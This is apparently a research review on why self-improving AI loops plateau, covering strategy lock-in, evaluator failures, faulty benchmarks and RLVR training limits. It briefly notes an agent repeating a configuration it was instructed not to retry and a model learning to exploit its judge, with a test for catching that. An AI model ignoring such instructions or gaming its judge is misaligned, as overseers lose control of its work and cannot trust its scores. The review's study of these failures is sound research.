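
Agreement between runs is harder to interpret than disagreement. On a task about storing database queries efficiently, the best single run, the best of the four-run attempts and the best fork-and-flush run all scored 27.05. That score could be the limit, or better solutions may exist that none of these methods can find.

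In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues gave three small language models a logic problem of adjustable difficulty and compared their results with those of a strong conventional solver. The models had to set variables to true or false so that as few conditions as possible failed. Runs of the same model agreed closely when the model nearly matched the solver, and also when it did little better than guessing. They varied most when the model got about halfway from guessing to the solver's result. So if several runs of a self-improving system stall at the same score, they may all have succeeded or all have failed in the same way. Comparison with the solver distinguished the two cases here, but an open research problem has no such reference.

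### Strategy lock-in

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents doing work much closer to recursive self-improvement. In PostTrainBench, an existing benchmark, an agent receives a language model that has only learned to predict text. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to train the model further and raise the model's score on a test. The paper analyses 1,338 of these runs, covering seven tests, four starting models and three agent programs.

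A change counted as *strategy* if the agent switched its training algorithm, the source of its data or the sequence of training stages. Changing the learning rate, cleaning the data or fixing a bug counted as *execution*. Of 3,557 transitions from one training run to the next, 74 (2.1%) changed the strategy. The agents otherwise adjusted the strategy they had started with.

The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with full supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's parameters to imitate example answers. Codex CLI usually trained a small set of added parameters instead. This difference appeared in every combination of test and starting model.

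The 2.1% figure is probably somewhat low. Lim and colleagues could identify the data source on both sides of only 1,401 transitions, and the source changed in 38 of those (2.7%). Strategy changes would still be rare after correcting for this.

Rarely changing strategy is also not a problem if the first strategy is good. The best evidence that it often wasn't comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition mathematics problems. Final scores on these problems stayed close to zero, yet even the agent that changed strategy most often did so in only 10.6% of its transitions.

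Lim and colleagues divide the distance from the best possible score into two parts. For a run that never changes its strategy:

total gap = strategy gap + execution gap

The strategy gap is the best score that any strategy allows minus the best score that the chosen strategy allows. The execution gap is the best score that the chosen strategy allows minus the score the run reached. Suppose a run scores 48, its strategy could reach 55 with perfect execution, and the best strategy could reach 70. The execution gap is 7 and the strategy gap is 15. If the run keeps the same strategy, it will level off at 55 or below, even though 70 is possible.

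These are definitions, and Lim and colleagues did not measure either part. Measuring them would require knowing the best score for each strategy, which is another limit someone would have to establish.

They next asked what would make an agent change its approach. They gave Claude Code, running on the model Opus 4.6, a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that examined its results and suggested improvements. This help improved the agent's execution. Averaged over three tests, the share of the gap it closed between the starting model and the developer's own finished version rose from 48.6% to 75.1%.

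The agent's choice of strategy didn't change. In one run on each test, it adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. Repeated suggestions are counted each time, so the 21 refusals represent far fewer separate decisions. On HumanEval, a programming test, the agent refused the same advice, to try reinforcement learning, 11 times. It wrote the scripts for reinforcement learning, and its journal recorded that fine-tuning had levelled off, but it launched 14 versions of fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The second agent ran on the same model, so the model could come up with the alternative, but it failed to act on it when it was doing the work itself.

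Finally, Lim and colleagues took one completed run on each test and restarted it from a point partway through with a new instruction. In one branch they told the agent only to reconsider its strategy, and in the other they told it to switch to a specific strategy, which included reinforcement learning on every test.

| Test | Agent's own continuation | Told to reconsider | Told which strategy to use |
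|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.76% | 48.0% | 65.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

When told to reconsider its strategy, the agent kept it every time. With the explicit instruction, it gained up to 17.44 points within the same remaining budget, so the original runs had stalled while better models were still achievable.

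The result is weaker evidence that the strategy held the runs back. Other runs with the same journal, library and adviser but no human instruction averaged 77.30% on GSM8K and 62.80% on HumanEval. The instruction therefore raised two unusually poor runs to scores no higher than the agent usually reached without it. The experimenters also chose the branching points and new strategies after seeing how the original runs ended, which a person directing a live run could not do.

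A human's choice of strategy at the start didn't prevent lock-in. On AIME 2025, before any training began, a reviewer persuaded the agent to spend most of its budget on reinforcement learning. The runs reached their best scores early. The agent then kept adjusting the new strategy without further gains, just as it had with its own default.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent is missing the decision to abandon a strategy. They propose making it choose explicitly after every evaluation whether to continue or switch, and training it on pairs of branches that show which choice turned out better. That might help with strategies the agent already knows, but it would not enable the agent to recognize when it has exhausted them all.

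### Ten weeks on one design

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed a single agent for about ten weeks as it designed an unusual image-recognition network. The agent tested roughly 100 ideas, one at a time, and kept only those that improved on the best design so far. It tested the first 67 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

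| Stage | Ideas | Share accepted | Average gain per accepted idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| Exploitation | 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| Saturation | 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| After the rules changed | 43–67 | 38% | 0.19 points |

The first idea accounted for about 80% of the improvement on these images. During the saturation stage, the agent tested 29 ideas and accepted six, mostly small changes to settings. The best design from this period was the thirtieth idea, with an accuracy of 95.10%, and the last 12 attempts failed to beat it.

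The experimenters then let the agent search the research literature and told it that it could change the code. Only two of its first 42 ideas had changed code, but 16 of the next 21 that Safdar and Saadeldin classified did. Accuracy rose to 96.59%. They call this a recovery. A larger share of ideas did work, but the average gain from a successful idea barely changed.

This case differs from the forgetting experiment because the experimenters changed what the agent could do. The agent may have first stalled near the limit of what small changes to settings could achieve. If so, the new rules raised the agent's limit instead of helping it find improvements it had missed. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that the agent received access to literature, permission to edit code and instructions to seek new mechanisms all at once. With only one run, nobody can tell which of these changes mattered or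 whether the agent would have recovered without any of them.

The agent's habits are clearer in the later stages. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it tested 18 ideas and accepted two. The second success was a technique borrowed from a published design. The agent's next five ideas were narrow variations on that technique, and all failed. A sixth idea differed more but also failed. In its notes, the agent repeatedly recognised the problem, with lines such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another variation on the same design.

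Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rules they had imposed. An agent that must build on the best design and undo every failure is carrying out a local search. It can't return to an older branch or combine two ideas that failed separately. The remaining caution seemed to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals even when the rules allowed another bold one. This division between the two causes is a judgement from reading the log, because they didn't test a second set of rules for comparison.

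A change that failed earlier can also become useful as the design changes. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories, it raised the accuracy of a larger network by 0.77 points. An agent that treated the first result as permanent would have ruled out a useful change, which may be one reason why forgetting helps.

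### Advice from outside the search

Forgetting is also a problem, because an agent without a record can repeat its mistakes. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two self-directed research systems on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks. At least six times, one agent tested training for 100 passes through the data, despite instructions not to try this again because it had failed. A useful memory would record which changes reliably fail without discouraging the agent from trying every similar change, but none of these experiments achieved this consistently.

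A system at Amazon searched for better ways to predict which book a customer would buy next. The score was how often that book was among six recommendations. Engineers had reached 3.79% by hand. An agent that could change only settings and the network's structure stalled at 3.73%, and one that could rewrite all the training code stalled at 4.17%. Adding a second agent that repaired the code before each run raised the score to 5.48%.

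Chandran and colleagues then added a third agent, the *Criticizer*, which intervened only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five attempts. It suggested a different area to explore and left the details to the first agent. In its most useful message, it attributed the problem to the input data, not the model, and recommended describing each book by the other books that people bought with it. The score rose to 5.98% in three attempts and eventually to 6.90%.

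Here, unlike in the experiments by Lim and colleagues, an agent did follow strategic advice from another AI system. The Criticizer ran on a more capable model than the agent it advised, and it issued a directive instead of one suggestion among many. Either difference might explain the result. The history also can't show how much the Criticizer contributed, because Chandran and colleagues added the agents one after another while the search continued. The final score also depended on the day of testing, and was 6.90% on the best of 11 dates and 6.18% on average.

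The other system grouped books into a hierarchy. Its groups had to meet targets for similarity, genre consistency and size, but no design met all three in more than 150 attempts. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the conflict between the targets was structural, not a matter of tuning. They may be right, but agents in the same project had stopped exploring while better designs remained to be found. A human researcher responded by designing a processing step outside the model, which the agent could not do.

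### Judging a version by its descendants

Some self-improving systems try to avoid stalls by keeping more than the current best version. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's design but accepts changes based on tests, without requiring a proof. It keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly picks one to modify. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the choice favours agents with high scores and few offspring. A lower-scoring agent can therefore still become a parent. In the two-switch example, the version with only the notebook, which scores 58, could stay in the archive and later be modified into the version that scores 75.

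The choice still depends on the agent's current score, which can be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent might score well because of a trick that suits the benchmark but makes its code hard to improve. Another might score slightly lower but produce better descendants because it has better tools for editing code.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang's group at KAUST introduced in 2025, therefore evaluates an agent by the combined results of its *clade*. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, so the agent's own result is one part of the total.

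| Agent | Own result | First descendant | Second descendant | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Y | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 18 of 30 |

In this invented example, X is the better agent today, but Y has the better clade, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose to explore Y's clade further.

It uses *Thompson sampling*: for each clade, it draws a plausible success rate at random, given the results so far, and it expands the clade with the highest draw. It therefore doesn't always pick the clade with the best record, which may be misleading after only a few tests. If all success rates were equally plausible at the start, Y's draw would beat X's a little more than three-quarters of the time. With more results, the draws for each clade would vary less, and the better clade would win more consistently.

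Wang's group also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could reproduce the behaviour of a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this value from the descendants it has produced. A clade with one member has no record beyond that member's score, and a line whose first few descendants failed may still lead to a much better agent.

Later systems also compare or combine branches. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lines handled the same task, to find habits worth passing on. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another method, Group-Evolving Agents, that combines separate branches. Either approach could bring together changes that a single line would be slow to find, though it still draws on what the existing lines have produced.

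### Agents and human contestants

People sometimes keep improving on a task after agents have levelled off. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an early example in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks. When agents and human experts each had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

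Those agents are now old, but *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Contest 014, the problem on which Tan and colleagues tested forgetting. Two agents, one of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, levelled off during sessions of up to three days. Two groups of human contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten eventually overtook both agents. The comparison used Elo ratings, which depend on who wins, not by how much.

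The human results prove that better programs existed when the agents levelled off, but not that the agents could have found them. The strongest contestants may have had ideas that the same model would not have produced however many times it was restarted. In that case, the agents would have stalled because they lacked ability, not because of their history. A rating based on wins also doesn't show how many points separated the agents from the contestants.

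*When Agents Slow Down* also proposes a way to decide how long a session should last, by comparing the gain from continuing it with the gain from spending the same budget on independent new attempts. At first, continuing gains more because the agent builds on its own work. The *scaling inflection point* is the budget at which the two gains become equal. Beyond that point, a developer with budget left would do better to start a new attempt, even without knowing whether the agent has reached its limit.

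## Stalls caused by what the system measures

Starting over doesn't help if the evaluator scores a better version no higher than the current one, because the loop then rejects the improvement. A loop can also stall when its evaluator scores every version correctly, because a single total score may give the proposer no clue about what to change.

### One score for many kinds of failure

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a loop that had only a total score to work from. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tries to raise another language model's score on a benchmark. In each round, the agent studies the results, picks a weakness, adds training examples meant to fix it, retrains the model from its original state and tests it again.

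One of the benchmarks, LongBench v2, has 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. An agent that saw only the total score spent seven rounds changing the mix of training data and settings such as the learning rate. The score rose from 53.4 to 55.0 and stopped there. Breaking the score down by document length explains the stall.

| Document length (tokens) | Share of questions | Share of added training data | Score at the plateau | Score after diagnosis |
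|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | 35% | 85% | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| 32,000–128,000 | 40% | 12% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Over 128,000 | 25% | 3% | 36.8 | 39.4 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 55.0 | 55.7 |

Most of the added data concerned short documents, which the model already handled well, and hardly any concerned the longest ones, where it did worst. Raising the score on the longest group to that of the middle group would add about 4.6 points to the total score. After the breakdown by length, the agent added examples longer than 128,000 tokens, and the total score rose by 0.7 points, or only three or four more correct answers. Repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by about half a point, so the diagnosis is more convincing than this first gain.

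The loop uses a formula to decide that it has stalled. After round *t*, it calculates the gain per unit of added data:

*r*(*t*) = (score after round *t* − score after round *t* − 1) / *d*(*t*)

Here *d*(*t*) is the number of examples added, in units of 10,000. Results from single rounds are noisy, so the loop averages each one with its predecessors:

*s*(*t*) = 0.3 × *r*(*t*) + 0.7 × *s*(*t* − 1)

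The loop declares a plateau when *s* has been below 0.1 for three rounds in a row. If *s* is 0.5 when all improvement stops, its next values are 0.35, 0.25, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, so the loop declares a plateau seven rounds later.

The threshold is small compared with the noise. On LongBench v2, a typical error in one round's gain would be a third of a point. If the round added 10,000 examples, that error would move *s* by 0.1, so chance could make the verdict come later or earlier. The formula also gives no value for rounds that change only the training settings, because they add no data.

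When the loop detects a plateau, it changes what the agent looks at but keeps the original benchmark as the goal. It has three responses, which it tries in order:

1. It analyses the existing results in finer detail, as in the breakdown by length.
2. It adds harder questions from the same benchmark. It chooses the hardest group of which a separate reference model still solves between 20% and 60%, since a group that is much easier or harder would reveal little.
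3. It adds a related benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form.

The loop keeps new training data if it raises the original score, or if it raises the score under study without lowering the original score by more than half a point.

Finer analysis worked best on two other long-document benchmarks, where 31% of the answers exceeded the length limit. The agent found that the model often started reasoning but never finished. The original training examples included written-out reasoning, but the added ones did not. Rewriting the added examples in the same format as the originals cut the share of overlong answers to 8%. One score rose from 87.2 to 90.3 and the other from 66 to 69, with no change in the content or amount of data. Both runs had therefore stalled below the scores that the same material could produce.

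The main experiment compared this method with a loop that saw only the total score, with a separate run of each on eight benchmarks. The average score was 66.4 with the fixed measure and 73.7 with the adaptive one, which scored higher on every benchmark, by 3.1 to 12.9 points. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the best models from the fixed loops used a total of 1.66 billion tokens of added data across the eight benchmarks and those from the adaptive loops used 1.63 billion.

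On four of the benchmarks, the experimenters also tried each response alone.

| Responses allowed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8 |
| Finer analysis only | 77.4 |
| Harder questions only | 79.6 |
| Related tasks only | 78.1 |
| All three | 82.9 |

The three responses gained a total of 7.7 points when used separately and 7.1 points when used together, so they seem to have fixed mostly different weaknesses.

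These results don't establish that the agent did better because it saw more. The harder questions and related tasks also led it to create different training data, which might have helped even an agent that saw only the total. Separating the two effects would have required a third loop in which the agent saw only the total but was told to add harder and more varied examples. Each method was also run only once per benchmark, and the published error bars cover repeated tests of the finished models, not repeated runs of the loop.

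A single score can mislead. In the benchmark MRCR v2, a model has to find one particular reply in a long conversation that contains several near-copies of it. For every 10,000 examples, training data made for the eight-copy version raised the score on that version by only 0.1 points but raised the score on the two-copy version by 2.1. A loop that measured only the eight-copy score would have detected almost no benefit from data that was useful elsewhere.

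The experimenters also let the loop revise its own harness, then used the revised harness on PostTrainBench, where Lim and colleagues had found strategy lock-in. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the average score rose from 35.7 to 42.3. The revised harness also reduced other faults, such as skipped validation, so the gain can't be attributed to the changing measure alone.

The method doesn't help when a benchmark has no informative parts, harder questions or related tasks. If the loop exhausts all three responses, it stops, but that shows only that it has run out of ways to examine the problem.

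### Evidence that never reached the proposer

An evaluator may have useful information that the proposer never receives. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes a stall to this problem. The loop it studied edited the harness around a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had to plan multi-day trips by looking up flights, hotels and attractions. A program checked the plans against the requirements, and another model, Kimi K3, read a report on each round and proposed edits to the harness.

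Over five rounds, the average score on 72 tasks the loop never used rose from 0.323 to 0.442 out of 1. On the 48 tasks it did use, the share of runs in which the agent repeated itself or ran short of steps fell from 39% to 17%. But the share of runs that produced a poor plan with no other warning sign fell only from 27% to 25%.

Tian and colleagues point to the report that Kimi K3 received. It began with figures on the harness's own interventions and never summarised which requirements the plans had broken. Kimi K3 had no tools for looking further, and the loop couldn't change which figures the report contained. For example, the report didn't mention that the agent was submitting several drafts instead of one plan, which happened in 25.5% of runs before the edits and 25.0% afterwards.

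Tian and colleagues' first attempt to supply the missing evidence brought no clear gain. In a ten-round run with a different model, Gemma 4 12B, the report began with a summary of the broken requirements. The recorded score rose from 0.330 to 0.386, but those measurements came from different days and machines. When they retested the first and last harnesses on the same night, the gains were 0.019 on the tasks the loop had used and 0.012 on the others, both below the 0.035 threshold under which they treat differences as noise. The proposer may have needed more than a summary, or perhaps no harness edit would have made the model write better plans.

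Training Qwen3.5-9B itself, with the original harness, cut the share of poor plans on the unused tasks from 28% to 5% and raised the average score from 0.323 to 0.454. The poor plans were therefore not a fixed limit of the model, but training changes the design space, so this result doesn't show that a better harness existed. With the improved harness, training again removed most of the poor plans, but the average score rose only from 0.442 to 0.449 because other failures took their place. Even a proposer with better evidence about poor plans might therefore not have gained much.

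The logs of these experiments also provide weaker evidence than the number of failures suggests. Kimi K3 made ten proposals for Qwen3.5-9B, and the loop rejected seven. Three of those were tools that the agent never called, so their scores don't show whether the tools would have helped. The other four scored 0.018 to 0.033 below the current harness, which is within the noise.

In an earlier run, a lucky evaluation set the score to beat too high, and the loop then rejected eight proposals in a row. Tian and colleagues now retest the harness after every accepted edit. In a run with a smaller model, three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop accepted them, and 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when it retested them.

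### A judge that falls behind

An evaluator that works at first can fail later, because an improved system makes different mistakes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found this in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (2026) with a driving model that explains what it sees and plans a path. A language model acted as judge, and its scores were the training reward. On the mostly ordinary scenes of the first round, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. On a later set of harder scenes, the correlation was 0.07. A revised judge reached 0.74 on the harder set.

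Their method, VeriFine, includes a test for this kind of failure. A second evaluator, which never changes during the process, compares the driving model's explanations with expert-checked answers for 2,134 scenes. Let Δ*P* be the change in this fixed score since the last check and Δ*R* the change in the judge's score. The test uses two quantities:

average of the last four values of Δ*P*

*G* = |Δ*R* − Δ*P*|

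If the average is close to zero, progress has stopped. If *G* is large, the judge's scores have diverged from the fixed measure. Zhou and colleagues run the check every 150 training steps, with a threshold of 0.5.

If the judge's score rises by 3 points and the fixed score by 0.2, *G* is 2.8, and the driving model is probably learning to exploit the judge. *G* is also 2.8 if the fixed score rises by 3 and the judge's by 0.2, but then the judge is missing a real improvement. If neither score changes, *G* is zero, which gives no reason to suspect the judge but doesn't show that it is reliable, since both evaluators could miss the same improvement. The fixed evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. It was trained on scores assigned by language models, so it may share some of the judge's blind spots.

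When the test finds a problem, people and an AI agent review disputed cases and revise the judge's instructions. Zhou and colleagues did this over three rounds. For each version of the judge, they trained new driving models from the same starting model, with the same amount of training, and scored them with the fixed evaluator. The starting model scored 60.56.

| Judge used for the reward | Random training scenes | Scenes chosen with the judge's help |
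|---|---|---|
| First version | 58.71 | 67.30 |
| Second version | 65.32 | 70.59 |
| Third version | 68.53 | 71.61 |

The judge and the training scenes changed together in the right-hand column, so their effects can't be separated there. The column for random scenes comes closer to isolating the judge's effect. Training with the first judge left the model slightly worse than before, while training with the third improved its score by eight points. A developer who had only the first judge and random scenes might have concluded that the model had nothing left to learn. Human experts helped revise the judge, so the experiment isn't evidence that a loop can repair its own judge.

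A model that reviews its own answers without new information has an even weaker evaluator. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had three small models from 2024 revise their answers ten times, in 144 sequences of arithmetic, programming, explanation and reflection tasks. Without outside help, the models changed their text less and less. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two revisions to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy in arithmetic and programming stayed level or fell slightly.

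In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at the third revision, such as a single verified calculation. The text changed 28% more just after the check than just before it. This is weak evidence that outside information can restart a stalled loop, because the check came before the text had settled and the 28% measures changes in wording, not improvement in the answers. A correct answer that needs no more work would also stop changing. In a forum post also titled *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling asks readers who think the effect is only a quirk of the measure to name a measurement that would prove them wrong.

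Developers seem to have drawn a similar lesson from other evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Almost every new system of this kind in their survey bases its criticism on an outside signal, such as the result of running the code.

### Faulty tests and exhausted tests

Errors in a benchmark can produce a plateau that looks like a limit of the system. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions.

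An agent that wrote correct code for all 500 problems but failed those 82 tests would score 83.6%. If its developer trusted the tests, the plateau would look like a limit on the agent's ability. A higher score wouldn't necessarily show more ability either. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass a test that rejects other correct ones. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

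The research organisation Epoch AI also had to correct FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, and no improvement in the solver can change that.

The corrected version of the hardest tier has 43 problems, and by September they had become too easy to measure further progress. QbitAI, a technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Even a much better successor could only solve the same 43 problems.

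Some measures become unreliable before they reach a maximum. METR estimates an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If one system had a true horizon of 20 hours and its successor had one of 40, METR's tasks couldn't reliably show the improvement.

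### Checking the evaluator

A developer whose loop has stalled can test the evaluator before paying for more search. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Confirm that the rejected changes actually ran. If the agent never called a new tool, remove that result from the count of failures and test the tool properly.
2. Score the current best version again, several times, alongside a few of the rejected ones. This can expose a record that was only a lucky score, and rejections that were within the noise.
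3. Test the evaluator on differences that are already known. A trusted solution or a stronger system should score higher than the current version, and the current version should score lower without one of its useful features. If the scores don't move, the evaluator can't detect differences of that size.
4. Read through the items that every version fails. Correct any faulty tests or wrong answers, then work out the highest score that a fully correct system could get.
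5. Break the score down by type of task and type of failure, give the breakdown to the proposer, and let the loop continue.
6. Compare recent versions on a fixed measure that the loop does not optimise. Ask people to rate a sample of recent outputs without seeing the judge's scores.
7. Add harder items and related tasks, and use them to score the rejected versions again as well as new ones.

If the loop is still stalled after all seven checks, the evaluator has probably not missed a large gain among the versions the loop has tried. It may still have missed a small one, and a gate that never accepts a worse version must reject some real improvements. The checks also reveal little about versions the proposer never suggested. One of those may be better, there may be a better version that the system cannot learn or run, or no better version may exist. The developer would then learn more by changing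 the proposer or the training than by measuring the same versions again.

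## Stalls in training the model itself

A loop with a varied proposer and a reliable evaluator can still stall if the model being trained stops learning. Most of the recent evidence comes from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. If it only adds reliability, the starting model sets a limit that more of the same training can't exceed.

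### Rewards and repeated attempts

In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. A program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The attempt's *advantage* is then

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

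To find out which problems a model can solve at all, researchers measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 92%.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large *k*, as in this invented example with two problems.

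| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does nearly three times as well as the original. With seven or more attempts, the original does better because it sometimes solves B.

### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RLVR. For mathematics they used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva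 mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

In one run they tracked, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. They concluded that RLVR mostly raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce, an effect researchers call *sharpening*.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's success on these questions.

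Even if the base model sets the limit, training stopped far below it. Yue and colleagues took the base model's pass@256 as the upper bound and compared it with the trained model's pass@1. Across six training algorithms, the gap was 42.6 to 43.9 points on new problems of the same kind. The bound also comes from the training method rather than the network's size. *Distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every *k* they measured.

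The bound also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would solve every problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a developer to run.

### Longer training and more attempts

Researchers at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2025 with ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts they gave it. But progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps.

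In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted training from that plateau. They raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512 and compared the result with continuing as before.

| Further training | Hours | Attempts generated | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 per problem | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
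| 512 per problem | 98.1 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 per problem | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by what happens to answers that no attempt produces. They treat each answer as a single token and let *Q* be the total probability of all the correct ones. One small update of size η, based on *N* attempts, changes *Q* by

(η/*N*) × [(*R*₊ − *S*)(1 − *Q*)*A* + (*S* − *R*₋)*QB* + *S*(*QU*₋ − (1 − *Q*)*U*₊)]

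*R*₊ and *R*₋ are the rewards for correct and wrong answers. *S* is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled answers. *A* and *B* are the sums of squared probabilities for the sampled correct and wrong answers, and *U*₊ and *U*₋ are the same sums for the correct and wrong answers that were not sampled.

The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be. If *S* is positive, the update pushes down every missed answer, including the correct ones. Fewer answers are missed when the model makes more attempts. An answer with a probability of 1% is missed 85% of the time with 16 attempts, but only 0.6% of the time with 512.

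This theorem covers one update to one token, whereas real solutions can run to thousands of tokens. It suggests why more attempts might help, but doesn't prove that they caused these gains. The experiment also cut the number of problems per step from 512 to 128 and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which implies a learning rate about 2.8 times as high.

The gains were also small. In a separate comparison with equal computing and more than 10,000 results, 512 attempts per problem beat 16 by a third of a percentage point, a statistically clear difference. On a few benchmarks, neither method brought consistent gains. Raising the number of attempts further may not keep restarting stalled runs. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem grows quickly with the computing budget and then levels off.

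Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau came from the training method, not a fundamental limit. Their result shows that training could find a better model of the same size, but not that the original recipe could have found it. Another 535 steps with 16 attempts gained less than a point on each measure, so the model may have been close to the limit of that recipe. Similarly, when Khatri and colleagues switched to more precise arithmetic, they raised a ceiling that was specific to one set of training choices.

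### Retesting both claims

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance, because the estimates for neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same attempts and so rise and fall together. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) therefore counted a crossing as real only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some smaller *k* and significantly behind at some larger one, on the same problems. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence.

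The limit on answer length alone could change the verdict. An attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as wrong, and the base models ran out more often. On one set of 1,000 problems, the trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind its base model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At 16,000 it seemed to fall behind, but the statistical evidence was too weak to confirm it, and at 32,000 it clearly did. The base model ran out of tokens on 30.6% of its attempts at the lowest limit and on 5.6% at the highest.

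Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longest limit.

| Trained model | Lead over base, 1 attempt | Lead over base, 128 attempts | Clearly falls behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

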